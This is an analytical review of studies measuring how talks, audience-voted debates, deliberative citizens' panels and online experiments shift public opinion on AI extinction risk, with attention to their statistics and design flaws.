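| Heard or read about the argument before | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

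One more person had heard nothing at all, and the totals add up only if that person also moved up. The groups arrived with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not simply have more room to rise. More likely, people who had read a great deal about the subject had already met most of the arguments. Kestin and Soares conclude that events like this are most likely to move newcomers. The finding is plausible, but it rests on very few people because the book talk attracted few newcomers.

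The fall among experts is much weaker evidence. Two people lowered their answers, and Kestin and Soares say that the group is too small to establish a trend. They suggest that experts may have been more impressed by the objection about human training data, but this is a guess, since they did not ask respondents why they had changed their answers. The term "expert" is also loose here, since anyone who had read widely could choose "expert level".

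Mean confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, with 31 people becoming more confident and seven less. Those who had heard only a little gained the most, at 0.80 points. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, though the correlation was modest (0.29, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about them. But listeners swayed by a fluent speaker would also leave more worried and more certain. A question that tested understanding could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the survey had none.

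Agreement on the global priority question rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two people. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%, or about 11 more people. Since 65 of the 89 people had chosen the top answer before Soares began, only 24 could move up. The question was a good measure of how sympathetic the audience was on arrival, but it left little room to measure the effect of the talk.

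Kestin and Soares compare their audience with other groups asked similar questions. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median risk of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, though their question did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. In a poll that year, 70% of US voters agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The book talk audience was therefore far from typical, even for Harvard.

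### Where 3,734 to 1 comes from

The study reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data. Readers can recalculate the study's ratio from the 29 people who moved up and the six who moved down.

Under the chance hypothesis, each of those 35 people was as likely to go up as down, as if they had tossed a coin. The probability of any particular sequence of 35 tosses is (1/2)³⁵, or about one in 34 billion. The rival hypothesis is the one that fits the data best. Because 29 of the 35 went up, it gives each mover a 29/35 chance of going up, or about 83%, and a 6/35 chance of going down. The same sequence then has a probability of about one in 9.2 million. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the ratio:

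(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The result is strong evidence that people who changed their answers were more likely to raise them than lower them. The ratio somewhat overstates that evidence, because Kestin and Soares picked the 83% after seeing the answers, and a hypothesis chosen this way can never do worse than chance. Someone who had predicted before the event that 70% of those who changed their answers would raise them would have obtained a ratio of about 800 to 1, which is still large.

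The calculation leaves out the 54 people whose views did not change, so the ratio would still be 3,734 to 1 if there had been 54,000 of them alongside the same 35 who moved. It also leaves out how far each person moved, so small changes can produce the same figure as large ones. Kestin and Soares also ran the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test that takes size into account. It gave a probability below one in a thousand that luck alone would produce such a lopsided result.

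Both calculations treat the people who changed position as independent. Friends who whispered to each other during the questions, or arrived with the same doubts, may have changed position together, in which case the 35 changes provide less evidence than 35 independent changes would.

Most importantly, the ratio doesn't show whether the talk caused the changes. It would be the same if Soares had lectured on the history of printing and the same 29 people had gone up and the same six down.

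### Whether the talk caused the change

Kestin and Soares had no comparison group. This matters less for an event that lasts an hour than it would for a course that lasts a month, because little news can reach the audience between the two surveys. But people may answer differently simply because they have had an hour to think about a question they first answered in seconds. They may also have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, which would be a demand effect. Kestin and Soares accept this, and reply that anonymous answers reduce the pressure without removing it. Someone who enjoyed the evening may still want to be kind to the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. A trial in which half the applicants wait for a later date would deal with some of these problems.

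The title also filtered the audience. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) gave the book's subtitle as "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All" and included the claim that the race to build such AI "has put us on the path to extinction". The hosts, which included the Harvard Book Store, charged from $0 to $31.88, according to Harvard Square's *Nate Soares at the Harvard Science Center*, and the higher price probably included a copy of the book. Kestin and Soares list self-selection first among their limitations. It restricts who the result applies to, but it cannot by itself explain why the same people gave different answers an hour later. A less sympathetic audience might have moved more, because it would have started lower, or it might have held more firmly to its views.

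Forty people answered only the first survey and 24 only the second. Kestin and Soares left both groups out of the main analysis and acknowledge that this could bias the results. People who found the talk unconvincing may have been quicker to leave. But to cancel the surplus of people who raised their estimates over those who lowered them, 23 of the 40 who answered only beforehand would have had to lower theirs, with none raising them. This is unlikely, because most people in the hall did not change their estimates. Including the missing answers could easily have made the average rise smaller, but probably would not have reversed it.

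The pattern by familiarity has its own weakness because people rated their prior knowledge only after the event. Someone who had just heard several new arguments might decide that they had known "a little", while someone who had heard nothing surprising might choose "a great deal". In that case, the change in people's views would have affected their familiarity ratings, as well as familiarity affecting how much their views changed. Kestin and Soares concede that these self-ratings may not match what people knew, but do not discuss their timing. The question could easily have been included in the first survey.

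The study also has a conflict of interest, because Soares both gave the talk and measured its effect, with the moderator as co-author. The study states both names and roles, but its limitations section does not mention the conflict. To their credit, the authors borrowed the wording of two questions from earlier surveys, reported that experts had moved the other way, and cautioned that results from one event with one speaker may not generalise. An analysis by an outsider, following a plan published before the event, would be more convincing. On this evidence, the event probably did raise the estimates of a sympathetic audience by a few points, at least until it ended.

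### The Munk Debate of June 2023

The Munk Debates are a Canadian series in which the audience votes on a motion before and after each debate. On 22 June 2023 the motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it. The debate sold out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

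At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Sources differ on the final vote. Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) gives 61% to 39%, the result shown at the end of the published video. A reader later commented with the final tally from the organiser's website, which was 64% to 36%. The same reader noted that the website credited the opponents with a 4% gain, as does Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) now lists a 3% swing. The best final figure is therefore 64%, a fall of about three percentage points. Rounding probably explains the 4%, and the 61% in the video may have been an early count.

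How the organisers collected the second vote matters more than the missing point. The voting system failed in the hall, so they asked people to vote by email afterwards. They do not seem to have published how many people did so. Von Wendt watched a show of hands among the people seated behind the stage and thought it was close to a tie, but this group was a small and visible part of the audience.

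A low response to the email could have produced the whole shift. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and nobody changed their mind. If 38% of the supporters and 43% of the opponents answered the email, the second vote would be about 255 to 142, or 64% to 36%. Opponents had a reason to be slightly keener to answer, since they could hope for a win.

Even with a perfect second vote, the three-point shift would be hard to interpret, because the larger side has more people to lose. If one in ten people on each side had switched at random, supporters would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, finishing at 63.6%. That rounds to the official result, so the shift could have happened without either team arguing better than the other.

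The net change in a vote is often misdescribed as the share of people who changed their minds. In a notice about an article in The Hub, Munk Debates (2023) wrote that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points was the net change. In the example above, 10% of the audience changed their minds, and most of the changes cancelled out. The Harvard study avoided this problem by matching each person's two answers, which showed that 29 people's answers rose and six people's fell.

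Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they were willing to change their minds, which the moderator called a possible record. This willingness was a poor guide to the size of the swing. At a Munk Debate about the mainstream media in November 2022, only 82% had said the same, yet the winning side gained 19 points. The Blaze reported that gain as 39%, apparently because the side began with 48% and 19 is roughly 39% of 48. Comparing swings between debates therefore requires checking whether each report gives percentage points or percentage change.

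### What an opposing speaker changes

Support for the speaker's view rose at Harvard, but support for a similar view fell slightly in Toronto, where two opponents were on stage. There are good reasons to think the opponents had some effect, though they may not explain all of the difference.

An opponent can keep disputing a point after a speaker has replied to it. When Kestin raised the point about human training data, Soares could reply and the conversation could move on, whereas LeCun could keep insisting that engineers would build AI to be docile because nobody would be foolish enough to do otherwise. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction was speculative and drew attention away from harms that AI already does. Bengio and LeCun had also shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for the same line of research. A listener who cannot judge the technical arguments but sees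 two such people disagree has a sensible reason to stay unsure.

Von Wendt, who strongly favoured the motion and admitted to being biased, offered a more tactical explanation. He thought the opponents used familiar ideas, such as that people have always feared new technology, while Bengio and Tegmark had to explain unfamiliar ones. LeCun may also have looked moderate beside Mitchell, because he accepted that superhuman AI was possible. Von Wendt calls these ideas highly speculative. One reader replied that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but that the reader had still moved a little towards Bengio because those points were already familiar. If that is common, a side can lose votes even when the audience thinks it argued better.

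The two events differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of an opponent. The audiences were different, almost three years of AI progress separated them, and the Harvard audience gave a probability while the Toronto audience voted yes or no. A vote on a motion can miss large changes of opinion, since someone who lowers their estimate from 90% to 55% during a debate may vote yes both times. It can also exaggerate small changes, because "poses an existential threat" has no agreed threshold. Tegmark thought a risk above 10% was enough to justify concern, and a listener who agreed with that number could reasonably have voted either way.

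A fairer test would use the same speaker on several evenings, decide by coin toss whether an opponent also appears, and match each audience member's answers from before and after the event. Researchers can do something similar online by adding counterarguments below half the copies of an article.

### Other audience votes on AI

Debates on other questions about AI have produced much larger swings. In 2016, Intelligence Squared US held one in New York on the motion that people should not trust the promise of artificial intelligence. Vice reported that 30% of the audience supported the motion at the start, 41% opposed it and 29% were undecided. At the end, 59% supported it, 30% opposed it and 11% were undecided. Undecided voters cannot account for the whole shift, because opposition also fell by 11 points. The Vice reporter was among those who switched.

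People who watched online voted the other way, 60% to 40% against the motion. Only 144 of them voted, and Vice gives no figures for their views before the debate, so it is impossible to tell whether they resisted the arguments or started with a more favourable view of AI.

A writer for IEET, an institute whose director was on the losing side, was surprised by the result and doubted that persuasion explained all of it. The motion was confusing because voting for it meant voting against AI. Some of the audience may have voted the wrong way at first and corrected themselves later. Others may have cheated. When the team with the largest gain wins, supporters can help their team by voting against it at the start and for it at the end. The Harvard survey had no winner, so respondents had no such incentive.

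In May 2025, 900 people in San Francisco watched a debate on whether truth would survive artificial intelligence. The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco* says that 68% began on the optimistic side, and that the pessimists won by convincing 23% of the audience to switch. It does not give the final split. If 23% was the net change, the optimists finished on 45%. If it counts only the people who joined the pessimists, others may have switched the other way, and the optimists could have kept their majority. Random switching could not easily explain a net change of 23 points, since almost two-thirds of each side would have had to switch.

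In debates in New York, Toronto and San Francisco, the side that started ahead lost ground. Sceptics of AI started behind in New York and San Francisco and gained support. In Toronto, those who feared extinction started with two-thirds of the room and lost a little. Three debates cannot establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with the leading side usually having more supporters to lose. The Toronto result therefore does not prove that a campaign group's warnings about extinction fail in a debate.

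Counting errors can also make the result wrong. In 2018 the Munk Debates announced that Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump, had swung an audience towards populism. The next day it corrected the result to no change. Bryson (2018) describes a careful procedure at a debate on AI ethics that year, where the audience voted anonymously with handheld clickers before and after, and could not see the results until voting had closed. Hiding the first result stops people from drifting towards the majority or siding with the minority because it is behind.

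Many debates have no opening vote, so the final count doesn't show how many people changed their minds. For example, The Oxford Blue reported that students at the Oxford Union rejected the idea that ChatGPT was better than their tutors by 52 votes to 17, but there was no earlier vote to compare this with. At a live event on AI doom in June 2026, Shapira defended a series of claims against volunteers from the audience, whose votes decided only when the next challenger should take over. No 2026 debate on extinction from AI seems to have published votes from both before and after.

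Some prominent people doubt that live debates are worth holding. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sceptical of AI catastrophe, to a public debate. Pinker preferred to exchange letters because he thought debates in person were confrontational and did not help people find the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed. An audience vote cannot settle whether debates help people find the truth, because it does not show whether people switched sides for a good reason or because of a good joke.

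## Deliberative panels with members chosen by lot

The organisers of a deliberative panel draw its members by lot, adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population on traits such as age and education, and usually pay members for their time. Members hear from experts with different views and discuss the subject in small groups, often over several days. At a public talk, by contrast, people who chose to come mostly listen to one speaker for an hour.

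These panels typically have 30 to 200 members, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes using them to decide how companies may use people's data. In a citizens' assembly, the members write joint recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a method associated with the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin, they answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussions and don't have to agree. A deliberative poll is therefore a before-and-after survey in which the discussions serve as a much longer message.

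### From 7,000 addresses to 40 people

A Swiss university, EPFL, held a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025 with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the selection in detail:

1. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, balanced by age and sex.
2. The organisers wrote to these people and invited them to fill in an online questionnaire about AI. 734 did so.
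3. Of those, 177 said they were interested in the assembly and free on all four days.
4. The organisers sorted the volunteers by age, sex, education and political position, and set a target for each category.
5. They held a weighted lottery, in which people from under-represented categories had a better chance of selection.
6. When someone declined, they drew a replacement in the same way, until they had 40 members.

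Only 2.5% of the people who received a letter volunteered, so the lottery reduced self-selection without removing it. Of everyone who answered the questionnaire, 44% had a university degree and 11% placed themselves clearly on the right, compared with 49% and 7% of the volunteers. The weighted lottery lowered the share of graduates to 37.5% but raised the share on the right only to 8%, or three people.

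A lottery can correct only for traits that the organisers measure and decide to balance. The questionnaire also asked how people felt about AI, but their answers were not among the listed selection criteria. EPFL suspects that the technical subject put off some people who felt they knew too little, and selecting the right number of pensioners or graduates would not correct for their absence.

Even so, these respondents' views were far less lopsided than those of the audience at the Harvard book talk. In the Swiss survey, 37% felt positive about AI, 31% felt negative and most of the rest were neutral.

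### The People's Panel on AI

In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on the safety of the most advanced AI. The AI Fringe, a separate programme of public events, aimed to involve more people and cover a wider range of subjects. As part of the Fringe, the campaign group Connected by Data and the social researchers Hopkins Van Mil ran a week-long People's Panel on AI in London.

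The Sortition Foundation, which specialises in civic lotteries, selected the panel's twelve members at random. They attended workshops and discussions and drew up recommendations for government, industry, universities and civil society. KCESP, a Cambridge centre for public engagement with science, arranged for them to question scientists about AI in health, work and creative jobs, and about AI and truth. KCESP reports that several members called these conversations a highlight of the week.

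KCESP does not report members' opinions before and after, and twelve people would be too few for a useful measurement. If the country were evenly split on a question, a random panel of twelve would divide 9 to 3 or more unevenly about one time in seven. The panel was better suited to showing what people ask and recommend after they have spent a week on the subject.

### Larger polls with comparison groups

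The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has run much larger exercises, several of them with Meta. The first one on AI chatbots took place over a weekend in October 2023, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants met in small groups by video (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Software managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet people and intervened if anyone was uncivil. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views. A comparison group of 1,108 people answered both questionnaires but did not join the discussions.

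The polling firm YouGov recruited people from its own panels, whose members had already signed up to answer surveys, rather than by lottery from the whole population. It interviewed 16,344 of them, and about a third were interested in taking part. YouGov then split the interested people into a group to invite and a comparison group. This strengthens the design, because both groups wanted to take part. But only 39% of those invited came to the weekend, while 74% of the comparison group completed the second questionnaire, so the people who deliberated were probably keener than the people they were compared with.

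Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, this time in five countries, which CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarises. A year later, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab polled Americans about a Colorado law on automated decisions, and its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the poll. In November 2025, the Lab brought together six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, for a forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarise the results, but neither gives before-and-after figures.

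| Event | Deliberated | Comparison group | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum, October 2023 (Brazil, Germany, Spain, US) | 1,545 | 1,108 | How chatbots should behave |
| Meta forum, October 2024 (India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey) | About 900 | About 1,000 | How AI agents should treat users |
| National poll, October 2025 (US) | 202 | 273 | Algorithms in work, healthcare and housing |
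| Colorado sample in the same poll | 52 | 67 | The same |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 | None mentioned | Chosen by members |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 (India, US) | 503 | None mentioned | Uses and limits of AI agents |

### Which opinions moved

The 2023 forum has the most detailed results. Chang and colleagues' figures, which subtract the change in the comparison group, show that support for letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them fell by 1.15 points in Brazil, 0.6 in the United States and 0.5 in Spain. Brazilian participants had given the idea an average rating of 5.1 beforehand. Support for using past conversations if users knew about it and could delete them rose by between 0.5 and 1 point in all three countries. Participants seem to have become more demanding about consent without turning against the use of past conversations.

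Across 36 questions and four countries, 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so most of the 30 are probably real. The evidence may be somewhat weaker than the tests suggest because participants could influence each other, as at Harvard.

Some of the individual results are weaker than they first appear. The largest German shift was a gain of one point for the idea that chatbots should draw mainly on national sources. But German participants had started 0.7 points below their comparison group on that question. If that gap arose by chance, much of it would have closed without any discussion. On another question, about using a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person, German participants' ratings hardly changed. The comparison group's rating fell by 0.57 points, so the forum's estimated effect was a gain of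 0.45. The discussions may have protected participants from some outside influence, but chance is at least as likely an explanation.

Participants also became more favourable to AI in general. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States, from 66% to 75% in Spain, and by just over four points in both Brazil and Germany. Chang and colleagues did not compare these changes with the comparison group's. CDDRL also reports large increases in several countries at the 2024 forum. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* reports that participants in a Norwegian deliberative poll with a comparison group became more supportive of AI in public decisions after learning about its use in placing refugees, helping people into work and deciding on parole.

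Participants may have feared AI less because they understood it better, but some of their warmer feeling may also have come from using it. Among American participants in 2023, the share who had ever used a chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two questionnaires, and in Turkey in 2024 the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. CDDRL also found that people had learned some facts about AI but still struggled with technical matters such as why chatbots produce false statements.

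Not every opinion moved in the same direction each time. The claim that people will feel less lonely with AI gained support in all four countries in 2023, by as much as 10.6 points in Spain, but lost support at the 2024 forum. The reversal is hard to explain because the countries and briefings were different and a year had passed.

In Switzerland, 39 of the 40 members completed a final questionnaire, and on average they viewed AI more favourably than before. They also called for a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. A campaign for regulation that measured only how favourably members viewed AI would have misread this group.

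### Who set the agenda and wrote the briefings

None of these events included catastrophic risk among its published topics. The companies' forums dealt with products, and participants could rate only the proposals they were given. In 2023, these covered whether a chatbot should remember users or flirt with them, but not whether companies should build much more powerful systems. The Colorado poll left out even generative AI, which produces text and images. Colorado's legislature has since passed another law on automated decisions, after several task forces had met (Vivek, 2026, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*).

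The more favourable views at these events do not conflict with the greater alarm at the Harvard book talk, because the talk was about a different subject. Neither result shows what a representative panel would think after hearing both sides of the argument about extinction.

The Swiss assembly is more interesting because its members chose their own issues. In the survey that preceded it, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members settled on the role of the state, education, work, the labelling of human creations, and responsible use. They wrote in their preamble that AI should be a "good servant, bad master" and that its power to make decisions by itself should have limits, but none of their 20 proposals dealt with losing control of advanced AI.

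Members may have cared more about other things, and they may also have followed their briefings. The main introductory talk covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Two members of parliament then discussed regulation, security and Switzerland's digital independence. The introductory speaker, Marcel Salathé, belonged to the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly. One of the proposals is for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL named as a possible recipient. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This is reassuring about how the staff behaved, but people new to a subject cannot easily notice what a briefing leaves out.

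As a safeguard, Stanford usually has outsiders check the materials. An advisory committee supplied many of the experts for the 2023 forum and vetted its briefings, which set out arguments for and against each proposal. Reviewers for the 2025 forum on agents included academics from India and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group. Outside reviewers can correct a one-sided briefing, but they have less influence if the sponsors have already chosen the topic.

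*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a global citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would be independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries would slow down together if each could trust the others to, and that inspectors hired by the companies to judge them by their own safety limits could not provide that trust. Connected by Data, which helped run the People's Panel, is the interim secretariat of Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to include citizens' deliberation in international AI governance.

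Balancing the briefings for an assembly on transformative AI would be harder than for one on chatbot settings. Organizers could give equal time to people who expect extinction and people who think the idea is silly, or they could divide the time in proportion to expert opinion. Members might reach different conclusions depending on which method was used.

### What organisers gain and what they pay for it

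The main advantage of choosing panel members by lot is that it brings in people who would never sign up for a talk about AI. Members also have time to hear an objection, ask about it and change their minds more than once, so their final answers should depend less on how charming one speaker is.

These panels are expensive for the number of opinions they yield. *New Paper*, from DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, acknowledges that assemblies use a lot of resources, work slowly and are hard to expand. The Swiss assembly took four days of each member's time, yet each member's answer still accounted for 2.5 percentage points of any result. Deliberative polls held by video can be larger, but the Colorado sample of 52 would have a margin of error of about 14 points even if it were perfectly random, so a shift in opinion would have to be very large to stand out.

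Another problem, which a bigger budget would not solve, is that after several days of briefings the members no longer resemble the public from which the organisers drew them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a deliberative poll describes a hypothetical public that has had a better chance to think about the issue, and only for the options on the questionnaire. Chang and colleagues call their results generalisable to the population of each country. That fairly describes their aim for the first questionnaire, but the answers given after the weekend can apply only to a population that has also spent a weekend on the subject.

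Panel members are briefed and question experts before giving their final answers, so those answers are a limited guide to how the public will respond to a message. An argument that persuades members after they have questioned three experts may have no effect as a 30-second advert, and a slogan that works well online may not persuade people who can question experts about it. A legislator could use the final answers to learn what constituents might accept after careful thought, but the answers from before the briefings would be a better guide to how constituents will react to next week's headlines.

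## Small online studies of articles, videos and single arguments

An online study costs far less than a citizens' panel. For about $1.50 per person, a researcher can have people read a short text at home and answer a few questions about it. Three such studies, published between 2023 and 2025, tested messages about AI causing extinction or taking control away from people. Their results suggest very different things about how easily opinion moves, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers asked their questions.

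### News items and videos in 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that wants the public to know more about threats to human survival, ran the earliest of the three studies in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release. It recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and showed each person one of ten items, with 50 people per item. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) lists three videos (a warning from Elon Musk, a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears) and seven articles, three of them from Dutch newspapers.

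Participants answered the same questions before and after seeing an item. They named and ranked events that could cause human extinction in the next century, and the Observatory counted a success whenever someone added AI to the list or moved it up. The success rate averaged 40% and ranged from 26% to 64% across items. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the same period, and the mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

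Rethink Priorities, which reused the open question in 2024, notes that it prevents people from picking a risk they had never heard of from a list. But someone who has just watched a video about AI ending humanity will easily think of AI when asked what could end humanity, so a rise on this measure partly shows that people were paying attention. Even so, 60% ranked AI no higher than before, so either they had not followed the item or it had not convinced them. In a later post, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Observatory called its method rough and said that some participants did not take every question seriously.

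A reader named Vasco Grilo noticed another weakness in the scoring. The Observatory counted a fall in someone's estimate as "no effect", the same as no change, so its count of successes could not show whether a message had backfired. This hardly matters for the open question, because only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI at the start, and few people could move it down. It matters more for the percentage estimates, where the change in the mean is a better measure.

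Videos raised the estimated chance of extinction by 4.8 points more than articles did. The Observatory calls this difference statistically significant, but it tested only three videos, and all the Dutch-language items were articles. The result may reflect those particular videos, or a difference between the two countries, as much as the format. Two readers of the summary disagreed about why the CNN video had worked. Geoffrey Miller credited Hawking's reputation. Jakub Kraus replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not been especially effective, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, who spoke very well.

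In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 per item, and added a 0-to-10 rating of concern. The results of this second round show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Item | People who added AI or ranked it higher | Rise in mean estimate (points) | Rise in mean concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | About 8 | 1.5 |
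| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article on an AI "godfather" | About 30% | About 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video on the White House response | About 30% | About 8 | 0.7 |

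The Fox News video raised concern less than any other item, but it raised the estimated chance of extinction about twice as much as the article by Barten and Yampolskiy. An organisation's choice between the two would depend on which measure it used.

The Observatory thinks trust explains why Fox News did badly on awareness and concern. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time after seeing an item from it, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. This is plausible, but the items also differed in content. A clip about the White House's reaction to worries about AI is a weaker case for those worries than an interview with someone who holds them. The groups were also small, with 50 people per item, so the 18-point gap in awareness between CNN and Fox News has a margin of error of about 19 points. To test trust properly, the Observatory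 could have shown everyone the same article and changed only the publisher's name.

It also found that longer articles tended to raise awareness more, and that the pattern was weaker for videos. Again, it tested few items, and there were some exceptions. For example, the Washington Post article was about as long as one from Salon but did much worse.

In the same April surveys, the Observatory asked whether laboratories should stop training systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share answering yes rose from 24% to 39%, and that support for a government ban if the laboratories did not act rose from 22% to 35%. Support for the voluntary pause was highest afterward, at 54%, among people who had seen the CNN and CNBC items, both of which argued for a pause. These people may have been convinced, or may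 have repeated the recommendation they had heard a minute earlier.

The sample was not typical of the country either. Peter Wildeford commented that Prolific's American participants are well educated and liberal, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The results are also old. In April 2023, about 12% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any material, while Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives a much higher figure for 2026. An article that introduced the idea to most of its readers in 2023 would now reach many people who have already heard of it.

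### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) describes a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. The group wanted to know whether the arguments it found weakest would also fail with the public. About 570 Americans took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or leave it substantially disempowered. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

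AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out each of the ten real arguments in a few numbered steps. One runs roughly as follows: humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better; AI will be like a new species that does both better than humans; so AI will dominate humans. Selected counterarguments are listed underneath, for example that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

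At first, AI Impacts also showed participants the counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. If people had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split at least this uneven would have occurred only about one time in 80. Many of those who lowered their estimate said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, and the mean rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24%.

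The counterarguments probably caused much of the difference, but AI Impacts compared successive rounds and did not randomly assign who saw them. Estimates may have fallen partly because nobody replied to the objections on the page, whereas Soares could answer each one that Kestin raised at Harvard. One reader suggested printing a response to each counterargument, to see whether estimates would rise again or settle near where they began. Someone can also find an argument fairly good and still sensibly lower their estimate. For example, a person who starts at 50% because of films may have expected a stronger case than the one they read, which had its gaps marked.

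Some answers do not fit any such explanation. One participant rated an argument four out of five, cut their estimate from 26% to zero and added a comment that was hard to follow.

Even the rise in the main round is uncertain. If exactly 500 people took part, about 100 went up and 75 went down, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven roughly one time in 14. A campaign could make the same data sound like a success by reporting only the 20% who went up.

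The eleventh argument was a placebo. AI Impacts introduced it, like the rest, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, as expected, but third from the top for being compelling. The rankings depend on small differences, since all eleven arguments scored between 2 and 3 on average, and each had only about 45 readers in the main round. Some readers may also have thought that AI music really did threaten something they valued. Still, a rating that puts an irrelevant text above most of the real arguments is a poor way to choose a message. Surveys of how "compelling" the public finds different warnings should include an irrelevant one for comparison.

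The arguments that raised estimates most described familiar human processes getting out of control: people using AI to impose their own values, AI making dangerous technologies easier to build, and change coming too fast for anyone to steer. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent came next. The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because campaigners often rely on it.

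A reader suggested that participants had started with higher estimates than the experts cited in the text. According to the text, typical experts put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at, for example, 0.4% to 5%, while participants had started with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. Someone at 24% who learns that experts say 5%, and trusts them, should lower their estimate. If so, the argument informed participants well, even though it did not raise their estimates. Telling people that experts are worried, without giving a figure, might raise them.

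### Buttons, sliders and text boxes

AI Impacts also varied how people entered their estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some chose from buttons marked with ranges such as 5–25%.

People using the slider changed their answers most often, in both directions. AI Impacts thinks this is because they could not easily find the same spot again. Someone who set the slider to 31% the first time and 34% the second may not have changed their mind. The buttons should have hidden small changes, but people changed their answers about as often with buttons as with the text box. AI Impacts found this surprising and could not explain it.

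The buttons also produced substantially lower estimates before anyone had read an argument. Nathan Young, who worked on the survey, suggests that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. With a text box, someone who wants to say "very unlikely" has to come up with a number and may type 10.

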